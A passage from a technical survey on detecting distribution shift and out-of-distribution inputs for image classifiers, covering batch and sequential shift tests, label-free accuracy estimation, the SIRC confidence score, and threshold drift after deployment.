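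1. It collects the probabilities the network gives each class on clean images and on the new batch.
2. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of probabilities.
3. It raises an alarm if any class gives a sufficiently small p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. With ten classes and a 5% false-alarm level, the p-value must be below 0.5%.

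With 500 images, this test detected 65% of the simulated shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, compared with 53% for the best alternative. The table shows how its detection rate varied by shift. The last two rows average over several kinds of change.

| Change in the test images | 50 images | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong noise | 53% | 83% | 100% |
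| Moderate rotation, movement and zoom | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Some images of one class removed | 7% | 33% | 70% |
| 10% of images affected | 24% | 44% | 66% |
| All images affected | 61% | 82% | 86% |

Even 10,000 images were not enough to detect weak noise reliably. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection on single images may be better when only a tenth of the inputs are affected. But the base-rate example shows that checking images one at a time also produces false alarms.

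The test also responds to harmless changes. When one set showed objects from one side and the other set showed them from the opposite side, it correctly detected a difference, although the classifier's accuracy hardly changed. It even detected a difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, apparently because the sixes in the two sets are drawn at slightly different angles.

To find out whether a shift harms a classifier's accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. They then checked the original classifier's answers on the images that the second classifier found most clearly new. This check needs true labels for only a small share of the batch.

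### Monitoring a continuous stream

A test designed for one batch gives too many false alarms when a team runs it every day. At a 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent daily tests is 79%. A monitor that raises few false alarms may still miss drift. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared tests over simulated 30-day periods on tabular data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rarely raised false alarms and detected drift on up to 90% of the days when it was present. Maximum mean discrepancy, another popular test, also raised very few false alarms but detected almost no drift with its default settings.

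Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. Their method needs a fixed set of clean images and one score per image. On CIFAR-10-C, that score is the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. The monitor works like a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed:

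1. It ranks each new image's entropy among the clean ones. With 20 clean images, there are 21 possible ranks.
2. It calculates the probability of each rank if nothing has changed. For the t-th new image and n clean ones, this is (1 + N) / (n + t), where N is the number of earlier new images with that rank.
3. It bets on the next rank at these odds, starting with imaginary wealth of 1 and learning from earlier images which way to bet.
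4. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

The first image has a probability of 1/21 of getting each of the 21 ranks. If it gets the highest rank, the second image has a probability of 2/22 of getting that rank and 1/22 of getting each other rank. The probabilities change because the first result is evidence that many ordinary images have a higher entropy than all 20 clean ones. If the data have not changed, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the probability of ever multiplying the starting wealth by 20 is at most 1/20.

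Kuang and Xia tested the method on a ResNet-20 with all 15 main corruptions at severity 5. The table shows how many corrupted images each monitor needed to raise an alarm in 80% of trials.

| Monitor | 20 clean images | 30 clean images | 50 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on higher or lower ranks | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Splits its wealth between two kinds of bet | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Standard conformal test | 176 | 61 | 40 |
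| Conditional conformal test | More than 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

The standard conformal test adds each new image to its reference set, so corrupted images soon make further corruption look normal. The conditional test keeps the reference set fixed but adds a cautious margin because the set is small, which weakens the signal.

The second kind of bet is on whether ranks move towards the middle or the extremes. In simulations where the scores became more or less spread out without tending to rise or fall, the monitor that bet only on higher or lower ranks almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations, while bets on the spread detected it nearly every time.

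The CIFAR-10-C result is encouraging because both the score and the monitor require little computation. But every image in the stream was corrupted from the start, and at the highest severity. Even with an 80% detection rate, the monitor may usually miss a few types of corruption. A change that comes later may also take longer to detect. In a simulation with 1,000 clean reference observations, the monitor needed 11 new observations to detect a change that came immediately, but 113 when the change came after about 4,000 normal observations.

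Kuang and Xia also proved that a long stream cannot make up for too few clean images if a method guarantees the same false-alarm rate for every possible distribution. When scores follow a bell curve and the false-alarm level is 5%, the probability that such a method with n clean images ever detects a shift of d standard deviations is at most Φ(d√n − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For the 0.21 shift in the earlier example, this upper limit is about 45% with 50 clean images and 99.9% with 500.

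### Estimating accuracy without labels

A batch alarm does not tell a team how many answers are wrong. Kalita and Singh cite work showing that average confidence, or agreement between several models, can predict accuracy on unlabelled shifted data. If the MSP matched the chance of a correct answer, its average over a batch would be the expected accuracy. Because it usually does not, researchers first adjust it using labelled clean images:

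- Temperature scaling chooses the temperature at which the average MSP equals the accuracy on clean images.
- Difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts the gap between the two. If clean images have an average MSP of 0.88 and an accuracy of 80%, a new batch with an average of 0.75 gets an estimate of 67%.
- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds the score that 80% of the clean images exceed. If 62% of the new batch exceeds it, the estimate is 62%.

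Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested these methods under 197 shifts. These included 95 corruptions each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, and skin-lesion photographs from seven outside collections. The CIFAR classifiers were trained on unbalanced data, where the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points. In the last column, each method uses a separate adjustment for each predicted class.

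| Method | One adjustment | Separate adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| DoC | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 4.45 | 2.93 |

Estimates that are off by 3 to 4 points on average can still reveal a serious loss of accuracy, such as the drop of about 13 points that Guérin and colleagues caused by brightening CIFAR-10 images. But this average includes much larger errors. When the test images came only from the two rarest classes, the methods were off by 27.0 points on average, and separate adjustments reduced this only to 21.7.

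*ALSA* (2025) describes the same weakness in average confidence and ATC, and estimates accuracy from the logits because the softmax discards information. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Guillory and colleagues had already found that confidence-based estimates get worse under natural shifts. Images from new classes create another problem, because the classifier mislabels all of them. If it gives them an average MSP of 0.8, they raise the estimated accuracy when they should lower it.

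An accurate estimate for the batch also doesn't identify which answers to accept. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers that reject uncertain images on CIFAR-10-C. As corruption became more severe, their performance fell further below what the best possible ranking of right and wrong answers would achieve. The paper recommends combining rejection with a better ranking or a separate check for shift.

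### Adding a second score to the softmax

Xia and Bouganis (2024), in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, wanted a detector that rejects new classes without losing the MSP's ability to find errors. Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), adds a score computed from the features. With the MSP as the main score, the combined score is

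−(1 − MSP) × [1 + exp(−b(s − a))]

where s is the second score, and higher means more familiar. By default, a is three standard deviations below the average of s on ID images, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. Setting up the method therefore requires no OOD images.

The factor in square brackets is 1.05 for an image with an average second score, so the MSP almost entirely determines its ranking. The factor rises to 2 when the second score is three standard deviations below average, and to 8.4 at five. At five, an image with an MSP of 0.9 ranks alongside an image with an average second score and an MSP of 0.20. But an image with an MSP of 0.999 and the same low second score still ranks alongside an average-second-score image with an MSP of 0.992. SIRC therefore does little to lower the ranking of the most confident mistakes unless the second score is extremely low.

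Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on ten OOD sets. One choice of second score, the residual, measures how much of an image's features lies outside the directions common in training. Another uses the distance to the tenth-nearest training image. The table shows the percentage of unwanted images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of correctly classified images.

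| Images to reject | MSP | Residual alone | SIRC with residual | SIRC with neighbours | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 56.8 | 20.9 | 11.0 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Textures | 36.6 | 46.6 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 22.5 |
| iNaturalist | 33.2 | 97.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 31.7 |
| Colonoscopy images | 26.5 | 99.6 | 27.3 | 22.4 | 14.2 |
| Similar new ImageNet classes | 59.7 | 96.8 | 60.0 | 59.4 | 68.7 |
| Average of the ten OOD sets | 41.3 | 79.7 | 33.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
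| Misclassified images of known classes | 52.1 | 96.5 | 52.1 | 52.3 | 69.8 |

The residual is useless on iNaturalist and the colonoscopy images, but combining it with the MSP worsens the results there by less than one point, because the residual tends to be high for these images and so leaves the factor close to 1. Adding the two kinds of score is riskier. ViM, which adds the residual to the energy score, accepts 57.0% of iNaturalist images, compared with 31.7% for the energy score alone.

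Xia and Bouganis also multiplied in several secondary scores at once, which made the gains more consistent across datasets but slightly worsened error detection. Neither version can separate images with identical features, and SIRC gains almost nothing on new classes that closely resemble the known ones.

How much the second score helps depends on how common new classes are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs show new classes, and the classifier gets 19% of the rest wrong, as this ResNet-50 did. At the threshold in the table, the MSP accepts about 981 misclassified images and 41 images of new classes. SIRC with neighbours accepts 984 and 33, so it prevents only about six bad answers. The energy score also accepts 33 images of new classes, but it accepts 1,313 misclassified ones. Xia and Bouganis likewise found that the plain MSP does best when most of the harm comes from the classifier's own errors.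 Their tests did not include corrupted images of known classes, so SIRC's gains may not carry over to shift detection.

### Thresholds after deployment

All of these scores need a threshold to flag a single image, and a threshold can stop working even when the score still ranks inputs correctly. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) gives an example from a system that recognises known ships by their radio transmissions and flags unknown ones. A threshold chosen for 5% false alarms gave 20.9% when the researchers reused it at least ten days later. The scores had shifted but the ranking was intact, so an AUROC computed on the later data would not have revealed the problem.

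In the example at the start of this section, such a change would raise the number of false alarms from 495 to about 2,070. Even if the detector caught all 100 shifted inputs, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real.

The researchers reset the threshold using known ships' signals from the first 4.7 hours of the 30-hour recording. False alarms returned to 5.3%, and the system detected 88.8% of unknown ships. When they used a smaller sample, false alarms fell to 2.2% but detection dropped to 71.4%. Image classifiers may drift at a different rate, but the same remedy applies if a team can collect recent inputs that it knows are normal. If those inputs come from a failing camera, the system will treat the fault as normal after the reset.

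A shift in class proportions can change the false-alarm rate even when the scores within each class stay the same. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that a single threshold on the maximum logit rejects images from some classes much more often than others. Suppose it rejects 12% of cat images and 4.2% of all other images. The overall rate is 5% when cats make up 10% of the images, but 8.9% when they make up 60%. In the paper's simulations with a CIFAR-10 classifier, the rate typically changed by about one percentage point. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each predicted class, which keeps the rate nearly constant.

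A threshold set on ID data also gives no control over how many OOD inputs it accepts. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) note that thresholds accepting 95% of ID images also accepted 60% to 96% of OOD images in OpenOOD tests. This share can change when new kinds of OOD input appear.

Their method adjusts the threshold using labels from an expert. The expert checks every input at first, and later checks everything the detector flags plus a small random sample of what it accepts. If the sample covers one accepted input in ten, each OOD input found there counts as ten. The method then picks the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, plus a safety margin, stays below a limit such as 5%. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extended the method to retrain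 the score on the OOD inputs the expert finds, which lets the detector accept more ID images at the same limit.

The guarantee holds only while the OOD data stay the same. After a change, both methods can exceed the limit until they have collected enough new examples. The first stage also requires a lot of labeling when OOD inputs are rare. If 1% of inputs are OOD, an expert has to label about 10,000 inputs to find 100 OOD examples. The detector saves no work until the safety margin is small enough.
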